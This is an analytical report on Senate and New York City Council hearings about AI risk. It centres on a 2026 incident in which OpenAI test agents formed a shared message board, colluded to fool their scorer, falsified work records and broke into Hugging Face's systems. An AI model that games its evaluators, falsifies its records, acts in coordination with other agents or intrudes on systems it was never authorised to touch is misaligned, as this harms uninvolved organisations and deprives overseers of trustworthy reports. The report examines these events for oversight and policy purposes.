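The former Meta employee told senators that there had been "very little clear progress" on the commitments AI companies had made at the White House in 2023. He relied on published reports for this and for his statement that safety teams had shrunk across the industry. He also said that the two Meta teams he had worked on no longer existed, though that alone does not show whether other Meta staff had taken over their work.

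He also told Blumenthal a joke that he knew was told at two or more of the biggest technology companies. Regulators are a bear, the companies are people running away from it, and the bear eats the slowest. By this logic, a company needs to spend only enough on safety to stay ahead of a worse one. A legislature could accidentally encourage this strategy by punishing only the worst offender, though the joke is hardly proof of how any company set its budget.

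Harris's evidence on lobbying was more direct, although it came from his work after Meta. As an adviser to a California campaign group, he had helped draft two state bills on election deepfakes, which were awaiting the governor's signature. He said he had repeatedly seen industry lobbyists arrive late in the process and ask legislators to change "shall" to "may", which would make a duty optional. He didn't identify the bills or companies involved. Senators could have compared successive drafts if he had given the bill numbers.

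He quoted ten chief executives to show that the industry's leaders claimed to want regulation. Some of the quotations were vaguer than he suggested. Arvind Krishna of IBM favoured only "light touch" regulation, and Mark Zuckerberg said only that Congress should "engage with AI to support innovation and safeguards". These executives could oppose most of the bills before Congress without contradicting themselves.

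### What the companies said

No one on the panel represented OpenAI, Google or Meta. Saunders predicted that OpenAI would say it was improving, but said that he and others who had resigned doubted it would be ready in time. He also told senators that departing staff stood to lose their equity unless they signed a non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong had already said in July that the company had removed such terms from its departure process, according to ITPro Today.

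Meta's president of global affairs presented the company's position to the Senate Intelligence Committee the next day. In *Testimony of Nick Clegg*, Clegg (2024) stressed Meta's commitment to free expression in a year when more than two billion people would vote. He was not there to answer Harris, and the two men never questioned each other's accounts before senators.

### Which harms mattered most

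All four wanted regulation, but they were worried about different things.

| Witness | Harms emphasised | Main requests to Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Saunders | AI-run cyberattacks, biological weapons, theft of models, loss of control over AGI | Outside tests before and after release, with shared results; an independent oversight body; a government contact and legal protection for whistleblowers |
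| Toner | Human-level AI arriving with too little preparation or oversight | Disclosure of tests and incidents; licensed auditors; research on measuring AI; whistleblower protection; technical staff in government; clear liability |
| Mitchell | Discrimination, loss of privacy, use of people's work without consent or payment | Research grants; records of foreseeable risks before development begins; confidential audits; whistleblower protection |
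| Harris | Election deepfakes, biased decisions, sexual exploitation of children | Liability for AI companies; labels on AI-generated content that are hard to remove; licensing |

Harris told Blumenthal that the date of AGI's arrival "might not be that important" for senators. He had found that researchers at conferences on extinction risk wanted much the same laws as he did, including licensing and liability. Mitchell also wrote that the solutions to present harms and to existential risk were "largely the same".

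Some proposals could address more than one kind of harm. An auditor could look for both discrimination and dangerous biological knowledge, and a whistleblower law could protect someone who reported either. But labeling deepfakes and protecting models from theft by spies address separate problems, and better model security would not help a teenager whose classmates have faked a sexual image of her. A legislature with a limited budget or little time would still have to choose between such measures.

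Mitchell and Saunders also differed on how a catastrophe might happen. Mitchell thought an AI system was most likely to do something like activate weapons and lie about it if its training data contained similar material, so developers could foresee much of the danger by studying the data. Saunders feared that systems would find novel ways to deceive their supervisors, which studying the data might not reveal. Mitchell acknowledged that researchers disagreed about whether models can produce things unlike anything in their data. She also questioned the pursuit of AGI itself and preferred models built for specific tasks, which are easier to test. Saunders wanted companies to prepare properly for AGI and believed people could work out how to make it safe.

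The sharpest exchange was about Hugging Face, Mitchell's employer. Citing a Stanford report, Harris said that Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that anyone could download, had been trained on thousands of images of child sexual abuse. Another company had recently removed its copy from Hugging Face, but Hugging Face still hosted other versions. Harris said he did not expect Mitchell to answer for the company. She replied that she had not known this and wanted to follow up, then explained that researchers who search for such images may themselves break the law. Harris opposed exempting downloadable models from AI laws, because a developer can never recall them. Mitchell preferred degrees of openness, with extra checks on who may download a risky model. She testified about Google as a former employee, but she still worked for Hugging Face, which had an interest in how downloadable models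 were regulated.

### What senators asked about regulation

Senator Dick Durbin wondered whether the government could regulate people who understood the technology far better than it did. Mitchell thought it could hire experts, but noted that large technology companies offered million-dollar pay packages. Toner said pay was only part of the problem. She knew several people who wanted to work for the government but had found its hiring process impossible, and those who got in complained about extremely old equipment.

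Senator John Kennedy pressed Harris on what a licence would achieve. Harris compared it with a licence to practise law or medicine, which a professional can lose for violating a code of conduct. Kennedy asked what the code should contain, and Harris said that AI systems should not harm people, discriminate or give harmful advice. These rules were too broad for an inspector to apply. Kennedy complained, with some reason, that the American people did not understand the witnesses and that he often didn't either.

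Mitchell paid more attention to how a rule could go wrong. If a law banned developers from inferring people's gender, they might be unable to check whether a model discriminated against women. She suggested that the government set a goal, such as fair performance across groups, and require companies to show that they had met it.

Padilla asked about new agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic would share models with the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, before and after release. Toner and Mitchell welcomed the agreements but had not seen the details. Toner expected much of the testing to happen in private, so Congress would have to ask the institute whether it had enough access, money and staff. CITP Blog's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, an account by someone who attended the hearing, lists independent testing among the witnesses' recurring requests, along with whistleblower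 protection and more research and training.

Senator Marsha Blackburn asked Toner about the difference between systems that think and systems that act. Toner replied that companies were already adding software to chatbots to turn them into agents. She called the results "pretty basic" but said that, as far as she knew, every leading AI company was working on agents, perhaps starting with assistants that could book a flight. She also mentioned a Microsoft executive's more ambitious idea of giving an AI system something like $100,000 and having it turn that into $1 million. Blackburn did not ask what such a system might do to get the money, and moved on to musicians' rights over their voices.

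## The Senate hearing of September 2026 on rogue AI agents

On 30 September 2026, another Senate subcommittee held a hearing on AI agents, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, where Mitchell was working when she gave her earlier testimony. Five witnesses discussed the breach and what Congress should do about it. Daniel Kokotajlo, the only former OpenAI employee among them, had left the company in 2024, two years before the breach. Much of what senators could learn about it came instead from outside researchers whom OpenAI had allowed to read its records.

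### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Each agent had to break into software through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. The agents given these tasks were usually the ones that began looking for ways to cheat, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests frontier models.

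OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but on the evening of 8 July one of them started a message board that others could reach. More than 50 joined within a few hours. They shared information, gave each other assignments and ran joint projects to fool the program that scored their work. One of these projects grew into the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July and wound down the next day.

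METR's president, Chris Painter, told the subcommittee that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). He said roughly 1,200 of them joined the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. METR had published the last three figures in August, but at that time it put the number of agents launched at "tens of thousands". Painter's lower number may cover only some of the experiments.

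The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring program worked. They already knew how to produce the data that would count as proof, but they expected the program to check the record of their work and fail any agent that had cheated. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built that check. If so, the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking Hugging Face.

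Hugging Face reported that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, and on 21 July OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a policy memo by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, calls this the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved organisation's systems entirely on their own. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, OpenAI later disclosed that the models had also got into accounts on four other public services, though the company found no evidence of wider effects there.

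### The outside investigation

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to examine what the agents had done, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They had planned to spend two days there at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps in it. They received the contents of the message board and about 1,300 records of individual agents' work. The records included each agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

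Nearly everything they read dated from 7 to 13 July, although the period OpenAI had set for them began on 26 June. In a summary published under the same title as the full report, Greenblatt (2026) lists what lay outside their agreement with OpenAI:

- whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked;
- how far the security compromise had spread;
- whether OpenAI had investigated the incident well and planned the right repairs;
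- earlier message boards, which agents had used during training since May;
- the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after 13 July.

The last two items come from a presentation OpenAI gave at a security conference, and the researchers did not check them. Their work is therefore good evidence of what the agents did in one week and the reasons the agents wrote down, but it offers little evidence of what OpenAI's managers knew or decided.

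The records from that week were so long that the researchers gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. The data was also missing a small fraction of the relevant activity. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but METR stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions.

METR took no payment for the work, though it accepted roughly $400,000 in free credits for using AI models. It also depends on good relations with AI companies. In a footnote, METR acknowledged that the researchers had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this had affected some of their drafting and editing choices. They stood by their findings. Auditors rarely admit this so openly, and the admission gives legislators a reason to ask what a less dependent investigator would have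 written.

OpenAI published its own 37-page report on 26 August, the same day the researchers published their 91-page report. The researchers worked from data that OpenAI supplied, and OpenAI drew partly on their findings, so neither report independently confirms the other.

### Hawley's letter to OpenAI

Hawley, now chair of the Senate Homeland Security subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation on 9 September with a six-page letter to Sam Altman. His most serious charge was that OpenAI "knew that the AI agents were exhibiting rogue behavior" and let the tests continue. Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, report that he called this handling reckless and was responding to findings from OpenAI's internal investigation. METR's work could not settle the charge because the researchers had not determined when OpenAI learned of the behaviour. The company's messages and staff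 were the most likely sources of an answer.

Hawley asked OpenAI 16 questions and set a deadline of 1 October. According to MeriTalk's account of the main demands, he wanted the company to identify every model involved and provide a timeline, with exact times, of the odd behaviour and the company's response. He also asked why staff had continued the tests after earlier signs of trouble, and about a second wave of attacks on OpenAI's own systems. He requested documents including source code, logs, internal communications and the agreements with the outside researchers. The agreements could show who had chosen the limits of the investigation and why.

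Hawley also complained that the researchers could not query the model behind 95 percent of the attack activity, and that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" about it. OpenAI calls this unreleased system its "highly-persistent internal model". His complaint about the redactions does not necessarily contradict METR's statement about them, because the way OpenAI built and trained the model could matter a great deal to a Senate investigation without changing METR's conclusions about what the agents did.

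Senator Chris Van Hollen also wrote to Altman, asking him to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information for assessing OpenAI's models. Blumenthal sent Altman questions with a deadline of 24 September, according to midian182's TechSpot article *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*.

OpenAI responded publicly to the first senators who questioned it about the breach. Its spokesman Nate Evans called the breach an important moment for AI safety and a warning about more capable systems, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). He also pointed to the company's "extensive investigation" and detailed report. The quoted statement did not address Hawley's charge that OpenAI had let the tests continue.

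### The witnesses and the empty chair

The hearing, listed on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's official page as "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks" (*Rogue AI*, 2026), took place the day before Hawley's deadline. All five witnesses took an oath. Besides Painter and Kokotajlo, they were Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI models; Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University; and Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a company that protects industrial computer systems.

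Hawley told the hearing that Altman had declined his invitation to testify. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the invitation had arrived on the Friday, five days earlier, and that the company had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Five days is short notice for a chief executive, so his absence is weak evidence that he had something to hide. But private meetings with members are a poor substitute for sworn testimony that the public can read, and no one on the panel could answer for OpenAI's decisions during the tests.

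Hobbhahn placed the breach in a wider pattern, telling senators that researchers were already seeing "scheming", by which he means a model knowingly deceiving people while pursuing other goals. In his account, *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026), he argued that models were improving faster than the methods for aligning them. Anthropic's model Claude had made a small model's training code run 3 times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. That is a sharp rise on one task, but it does not measure how well Claude would do the rest of a researcher's job.

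He wanted Congress to require independent evaluations of models while companies develop and use them internally, and to preserve the chain of thought so that people can inspect it. Groups like Apollo would presumably do some of these evaluations, so he had a professional interest in the proposal. The July breach was still a good argument for it, because the agents did the damage during an internal test, so a check just before public release would have come too late.

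Gaudette testified about people who use AI for attacks, which is a different problem from agents that act against instructions. He described an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in which an AI system pointed the attacker towards the network that runs the utility's equipment and rapidly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. In his view, AI was making known attacks faster and easier rather than creating new kinds, and many small American utilities lacked the staff and money to monitor their networks properly.

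### What Kokotajlo knew from OpenAI

Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit. His five-minute statement, which he published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), covers his time at OpenAI in two sentences. His job there included forecasting the future of AI. He resigned partly because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly, and partly to speak more freely about the industry.

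Both are direct observations, since he knew his own job and his own reasons. But he did not describe any decision or event that had made him lose confidence in OpenAI, so senators could not judge from the statement whether he had been right to lose it. Saunders had told them much more about the inside of the company two years earlier.

Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI may also have influenced some of his general judgments. He said that alignment was "more like psychology than engineering" and that technology companies were likely to mistake a temporary patch for a solution because they were used to moving fast. He did not connect either remark to anything he had seen at OpenAI.

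### What he took from others

Everything Kokotajlo said about how the companies work today was second-hand, because it concerned events after he left. He told senators that AI systems now write almost all the code at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the companies were starting to train them to do the rest of the research. He gave no source for this in his spoken statement. Hobbhahn cited an Anthropic figure that Claude led 26 percent of the company's internal AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. That figure fits Kokotajlo's description of an early stage, but it comes from the company itself.

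He had better support for his claim that staff increasingly depend on AI to understand their own work. He quoted a public statement by Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote that he barely looked at raw code anymore and struggled to engage closely with the model's explanations. This was Selsam's first-hand account of his own habits, relayed by a former OpenAI employee. The subcommittee could have called Selsam to ask whether his colleagues worked the same way.

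Several of Kokotajlo's claims about the July breach can be compared with what the outside researchers found.

| Kokotajlo's claim | What the investigation adds |
|---|---|
| The swarm that attacked Hugging Face was about a thousand strong | METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and 700 in the attack |
| The agents knew the attack was outside their assigned tasks | METR found agents that recognised this in their written reasoning and joined anyway |
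| AI systems have tried to fool graders and doctor records of their activity | METR found false entries in about 7 percent of the records it evaluated, all on a small scale; Greenblatt adds that the researchers did not see agents alter the original source of those records |
| There were several rogue swarms, and at least one seriously compromised OpenAI's internal infrastructure | OpenAI had itself described earlier message boards and a compromise of its infrastructure, but METR did not investigate either |
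| METR could investigate only one incident and had six days on the premises | METR gives the same scope and number of days, and adds that OpenAI extended the original two-day visit |

His summary was mostly fair. But he probably relied on the published findings, so a senator should not treat his agreement with them as independent evidence.

Kokotajlo said that the agents had "apparently" undergone some alignment training and had reasonable-looking scores on alignment evaluations. This claim went beyond the findings in the table and could matter more to regulators than any of them. If it is right, models that looked acceptable in tests then attacked another company, and any law that relies on companies passing such tests would have to account for that. OpenAI's training and test records could settle the question, and a senator could have asked Kokotajlo where he got the information.

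### What he forecast

Kokotajlo estimated about a 50 percent chance that AI companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028. He said the companies might then run swarms hundreds of times larger than the one in July, and people would supervise them much as a board supervises a company, through explanations written by the AI systems themselves. He feared that if agents went out of bounds again in a year or two, people might not notice until it was too late.

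Hobbhahn also told senators that the leading companies could develop fully automated AI researchers within two years. Two forecasters who follow the same public evidence may agree because they share a mistake, so Hobbhahn's estimate adds only modest support for Kokotajlo's number. Kokotajlo's forecasting record is a better guide to how seriously to take it.

He expected people to miss bad behaviour for three reasons. First, models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so he expected good behaviour in tests to become almost worthless as evidence of how they would behave in new situations. Second, he thought the chain of thought was becoming harder to read. Third, as models become expert hackers, they might hide the traces of what they did.

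Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hobbhahn how long it would be before AI systems communicated in ways that people could not clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," he replied, meaning that they had started doing so a year earlier. In 2025, researchers studying an OpenAI model had seen reasoning that was partly not in English and that they could not fully understand. METR was also unsure what some passages in the July records meant, but it could still work out from the agents' reasoning why they had joined the attack.

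Kokotajlo wanted the government to make the companies far more open. He compared METR to an inspector whom Jurassic Park invited to study one worker's death but barred from asking about the other escaped dinosaurs. He also wanted the government to cut the share of computing power that companies use for AI research from around half to, for example, 10 percent. He called the figure of one half a recent estimate but did not say whose it was. To write such a limit into law, Congress would first need the companies' accounts and a definition of AI research.

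He also said that Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had agreed on the need to slow down but had not yet "meaningfully" done so. Solender and Curi reported earlier in September that the breach had led OpenAI to slow the release of a model. By his own test, that would count as meaningful only if it slowed progress towards automated research.

### Painter and the records

In his written testimony, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), Painter told senators that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information" about what AI systems had done. He had much more such information about the breach than Kokotajlo did. He was not among the three people who had worked at OpenAI's premises, so he too was passing on what others had found. But senators knew which of his colleagues had done the work and could read about their methods and the work's limits, while Kokotajlo's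 listeners could not trace "recent estimates" in the same way.

Painter testified that the agents had spent days trying to conceal their cheating, and that the attack on Hugging Face was "just an offshoot" of a more ambitious goal. According to Greenblatt's summary, the agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer and "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans." A senator who had just heard Hobbhahn discuss scheming might have misunderstood Painter to mean that the agents were plotting against their human supervisors. An AI system that falsifies its records is dangerous no matter whom it is trying to fool, but the July records are weak evidence that these agents wanted to mislead people.

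Painter had more reason than Kokotajlo to be cautious, because METR needs companies to give it access again. In August, METR had thanked OpenAI for being forthcoming and called the exercise an excellent precedent. Kokotajlo was not asking OpenAI for access, so he could complain about the same six days. Painter still asked companies and the government to publish more about what frontier models can do, how well safeguards work and when agents misbehave, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). Several senators backed him. Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that nobody knew how many such incidents there had been, since companies might never report many of them.

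### The argument over China

Kokotajlo's proposal to slow research raised the question of China, which divided the senators most, though he had not mentioned China in his spoken statement. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said China would not pause if the United States did. Rick Scott, also a Republican, warned that the Chinese Communist Party wanted to destroy the American way of life and that the country had to stay competitive. Gary Peters, a Democrat, shared the worry. He thought policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", because the United States could lose its position if it adopted limits and China did not adopt similar ones.

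Gallego, another Democrat, found it hard to believe that the Chinese government, which tightly restricts the internet and social media, would let rogue agents loose in its own economy. He had a point about uncontrolled agents, since a breach like the one in July would be just as unwelcome in Beijing. But this does not fully answer Peters, because China could monitor its agents closely and still develop more capable models as fast as it can.

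Part of the disagreement came from treating every safeguard as a slowdown. Kokotajlo's proposed cut in computing power would deliberately slow American research, so the senators' worry about China applies to it. A duty to report incidents would delay the companies far less. Ashley Moody, a Republican, asked the witnesses about reporting and information sharing, which suggests that senators who oppose a slowdown might still accept some rules.

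### Who should pay

Hawley repeatedly raised liability at the hearing. "If you break it, you pay for it," he said, and he saw no reason to exempt AI companies from a rule that other manufacturers follow. His letter to Altman had cited three Anthropic researchers who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, but he told the hearing that he did not know whether such warnings were accurate. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he objected to executives who talked about the end of the world while avoiding responsibility for the harm their products cause. He also rejected an antitrust exemption that would let AI companies work together, which makes a slowdown agreed among the companies less likely.

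The Democrats put more emphasis on compulsory safety standards. At the White House the day before, AI executives had signed voluntary commitments that President Trump called "morally binding". Blumenthal answered that a company could choose to stop being morally bound. Most of the subcommittee's Republicans stayed closer to the president's position than to Hawley's.

Ohm explained that victims could already sue under state negligence or product liability law, and that federal and state laws forbid unfair or deceptive business practices. Criminal law fits less well, because hacking offences often require proof of intent, a standard written for people. He urged Congress to consider strict liability when agents cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm even if nobody proves that it was careless.

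The bill Hawley had announced the day before would make companies liable for designing agents recklessly and users liable for deploying them recklessly, although his slogan sounds like strict liability. The difference could decide a case like Hugging Face's. Ohm's version might not cover the breach, because METR described stolen access and data rather than injury or a failing power grid. Under Hawley's plan, someone would have to prove that OpenAI had been reckless.

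Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had already sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's computer-access law. It asked a judge to bar the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, but did not seek damages. OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit" while acknowledging that the breach was serious.

Krishnan reports that the hearing closed without agreement on next steps. To judge recklessness, a court or committee would have to find out what OpenAI's staff knew while the agents were running and when they could have stopped the agents, and none of the five witnesses was there at the time.

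## The New York City Council hearing of October 2026

Kokotajlo testified again on 5 October, five days after the Senate hearing, this time to the New York City Council. That day the council questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta under oath, as well as three former AI researchers. The best known was Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September.

### Coxon's resignation

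Coxon was a little-known engineer at Anthropic until he announced his departure in a series of social media posts, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSAT. He had also worked at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and warned that AI could become too powerful for people to control. Julie Menin, the council's speaker, asked him to appear as she urged AI whistleblowers to testify about a package of bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). He came voluntarily and in person.

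Days after Coxon resigned, Amodei, Altman and Musk all said they agreed that AI development needed to slow down. Coxon's posts may have pushed them to say so, but the breach of Hugging Face had already put the industry under pressure. Coxon's remaining dispute with Amodei, his former chief executive, was therefore largely about whether the companies were acting on that view.

Coxon told the council that towards the end of his time at Anthropic he was trying to "automate" himself, and that AI was nearly capable of it. *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Coxon saw the biggest risk in the code at AI companies. He said AI now wrote most of it, "and people do not check it that carefully anymore."

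He described his own job from direct observation. He could also have seen how his colleagues at Anthropic checked code, but he was less well placed to describe current practice at OpenAI. Selsam's public remark that he barely looked at raw code anymore offers some support for the claim about OpenAI. How much code AI writes matters less than how well people check it. A company's records of how many AI-written changes a person had approved, and how many serious faults had got through, could help show how well the code was checked.

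He made a much broader claim when he told the council, "We do not know how to control any AI system yet." Taken literally, this is too strong, because most AI products do roughly what their users ask most of the time. He may have meant that no developer can guarantee control, which is easier to defend after July.

### Who came, and who needed a subpoena

According to *New York City writes bill to rein in AI* (Gioino, 2026), the council had called Altman and the heads of other AI companies to testify. The companies sent other employees instead. Logan Graham runs Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities. Morgan Dwyer is OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, Alice Friend works on AI policy at Google, and Shane Cahill works on it at Meta. Graham was therefore the most likely of the four to have seen alarming behaviour in a model himself, while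 the others were better placed to explain their companies' positions.

Meta was the first company to agree to attend. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed only after Menin's office warned that the council could subpoena them. SpaceXAI, the Musk company that makes the Grok chatbot, did not respond to the council's requests. The council subpoenaed it in late September, but it still sent nobody.

To compel SpaceXAI to comply, the council would have to ask the New York State Supreme Court, which is a trial court despite its name, to enforce the subpoena, as Expansión's *Elon Musk al estrado* (2026) explains. Menin said before the hearing that she would do so. A later council press release calls the subpoena the council's first on record against a private actor and says it was issued after SpaceXAI missed the hearing. But *'These firms owe it to the public'* (Stan, 2026) had reported the subpoena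 on 29 September, so SpaceXAI defied a legal order, not just an invitation, when it stayed away.

Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, also testified under subpoena. Turner had already confirmed that he planned to attend, so the subpoena does not show that he was reluctant. A subpoena can suit a willing witness, who can then say he had to appear.

Both men and the four company representatives spoke by video, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. Swissinfo's *SpaceX testifica ante el Concejo Municipal de Nueva York* reports that the three former researchers also testified under oath. Federal laws on lying to Congress do not cover a city council, so a prosecutor would have to use New York law against a witness who lied.

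The hearing was the first of the full 51-member council since 2022, according to Stan's *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (2026). CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX to testify at NYC Council meeting on AI safety* reports that it lasted nearly ten hours, and the schedule listed 14 panels. With so many speakers, members had limited time to press any one of them.

### Two accounts of company culture

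Coxon blamed a startup mentality of moving fast, breaking things and fixing them later. He thought this worked for a photo-sharing app but was "extremely reckless" for a technology as powerful as AI. Kokotajlo repeated his Senate argument that such companies easily mistake a temporary patch for a solution.

He also told the council that it took OpenAI "days" to find out what its agents had done in July. This and Hawley's charge that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue could both be true, if staff noticed odd behaviour early but did not realise that the agents had broken into another company. The two accounts would still point to different failures. A company that missed the attack needs better monitoring, but if it saw warning signs and carried on, it needs someone with the authority to stop a test.

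The company representatives said they were focused on safety and that their systems were already improving people's lives. Graham warned that "getting this wrong has real consequences" and said Anthropic welcomed "smart regulation". Dwyer said she shared the council's commitment to developing AI safely.

These statements describe what the companies intend, not how people work, which was Coxon's subject. Executives can sincerely support safety work in a company that promotes people for launching products, as Mitchell had told senators about Google. To decide between the two accounts, the council would need to know what happens when safety work delays a launch, and it cannot learn that from a policy executive's general assurance.

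Turner told the council that he had left Google DeepMind in June after Google signed a deal with the Pentagon that contained no restrictions against "killer robots or mass spying". He had tried to stop the deal by sending 25 pages of contract language and oversight measures to Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive. Hassabis passed them to two senior policy executives, Allan Dafoe and Owen Larter. By Turner's account, Google signed while they were still reviewing the proposals, and they never finished.

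Emails and the date of the contract could confirm most of this account, but Google's conduct is harder to judge. Hassabis could have ignored the document but sent it to two senior people, which suggests that he took it at least somewhat seriously. Google also had no obvious duty to let an alignment researcher delay a contract. But if the company signed before its executives had finished their review, the review could not have changed the terms, and Turner had good reason to think his effort was wasted. The contract would show whether he was right about the missing restrictions.

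Turner had first described the episode in an essay in July. At the hearing he also criticised Hassabis's proposal for an industry-funded oversight body. His experience partly supports this criticism, because he had watched an internal review fail to delay a deal. However, an outside body might be more independent than two of Google's own executives.

### China again

Menin asked how to balance the development of frontier models against the race with China, the question that had divided senators the week before. Turner answered that China was "not our only potential adversary". He thought there was a reasonably high chance that American companies were building another, a misaligned AI that might one day be more powerful than China.

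BKReader's *AI Could ‘End in Human Extinction’* quoted Kokotajlo arguing that the country should stop its own companies from risking people's lives even if China might later do something just as dangerous. His argument is strong if American development is likely to be catastrophic, since developing the technology first would then be no protection. It will not persuade someone who thinks that risk is small and fears Chinese dominance more. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how likely American companies are to lose control of their systems, which is close to what Menin asked the company representatives.

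### Menin's request for a number

Menin asked each of the four to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario". Dwyer said she did not know and did not think it mattered whether the chance was 1, 10 or 20 percent, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". In her view, companies should not train a model unless they can make an extremely strong case that people can keep it under control.

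Menin called this "flippant at best". Dwyer then repeated that the commitment to safety mattered, not the percentage. Cahill said he did not have a precise framework in front of him for quantifying the risk. Menin concluded that no company there could quantify it, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026).

The former researchers were more willing to give odds. Coxon thought that on the current path humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI, which could end in extinction. Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". Amodei had also given an estimate of 10 to 25 percent, which Toner quoted to senators in 2024. Menin could have asked Graham whether Anthropic still stood by its chief executive's figure.

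A numerical estimate of the chance of catastrophe would have been useful to the council. If a company put the chance at 10 percent and kept training larger models, its representative would have to explain why. The council could also compare the estimate with what the company told investors, or with what its staff believed. Even 1 percent would be enormous by the standards of other dangerous industries such as aviation, where no regulator would let an airline fly if one flight in a hundred crashed.

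But the figures people gave are hard to compare because they describe different events. Losing control of AI is a broader outcome than an AI takeover, and neither necessarily means extinction, which Coxon called possible without saying how likely. Coxon and Turner might therefore disagree less than their estimates suggest. A useful estimate would also need a date, since a 10 percent chance by 2030 calls for faster action than a 10 percent chance by 2100.

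Turner's figure of one in three is a personal judgment. No one could calculate it from past cases, because AI has never taken over a country or caused a comparable disaster. METR, by contrast, could count the agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face.

A legislator deciding whether to pass a particular bill also needs to know how much it would reduce the overall risk. If the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent and a law removes one hundredth of that risk, the chance falls by 0.2 percentage points. If the chance is only 1 percent but a different law halves it, the chance falls by 0.5 points. The second law prevents two and a half times as much expected harm, although it deals with a risk one-twentieth the size.

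Dwyer therefore had a point. If 1 percent and 20 percent call for the same response, nobody needs to settle the exact figure before acting. Menin's "flippant" was a little harsh, because Dwyer described a demanding standard that would stop a company from even training a dangerous model.

Dwyer's answer was weaker on whether OpenAI meets that standard. She rejected a 1 percent chance of catastrophe but did not know what the chance was, so she could not assure the council that it was lower. OpenAI's agents had also broken out of an internal test less than three months earlier. The obvious follow-up was to ask what case OpenAI had made for the models it was training, who had judged that case, and what result would have led the company to stop. Company records contain the answers to those questions, even if nobody can agree on a percentage.

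Menin did ask the four companies for a more concrete promise not to release any model that failed an internal or outside test. Such a promise is easier to check than a probability. However, it would not have prevented the July breach, which happened during testing, and a company could keep the promise by setting an easy test.

She also raised a remark by Altman, published the day before, that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. Dwyer replied that some risks were clearly unacceptable but that OpenAI wanted as many people as possible to benefit. This reply is consistent with Altman's remark if Altman meant ordinary harms and not catastrophes. But it left open which harms the public should accept and who would decide, questions a legislature might reasonably want to answer itself.

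### What happens to staff who object

Two of the former researchers had resigned in protest that year. Turner complained that Google had ignored him and signed the contract. A law against retaliation would not have helped him with that.

Council members also asked Dwyer about researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, allegedly for sharing information about rogue agents. Dwyer said she had not been involved in the decision and did not know whether that was the reason, according to Kevin Dugan of the *Wall Street Journal*. She said OpenAI had "strong internal policies" against retaliation toward employees who report safety concerns.

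Even if Dwyer's answer was entirely true, it gave the council little information about the dismissals. Managers may not follow a company's policy, and checking whether they did requires looking at particular cases, starting with the one the council had asked about. Dwyer had taken no part in that decision, so her oath was of little help. A legislature that wants to know why a company fired someone needs testimony from the manager who decided, or the messages in which managers discussed it.

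### SpaceXAI testifies

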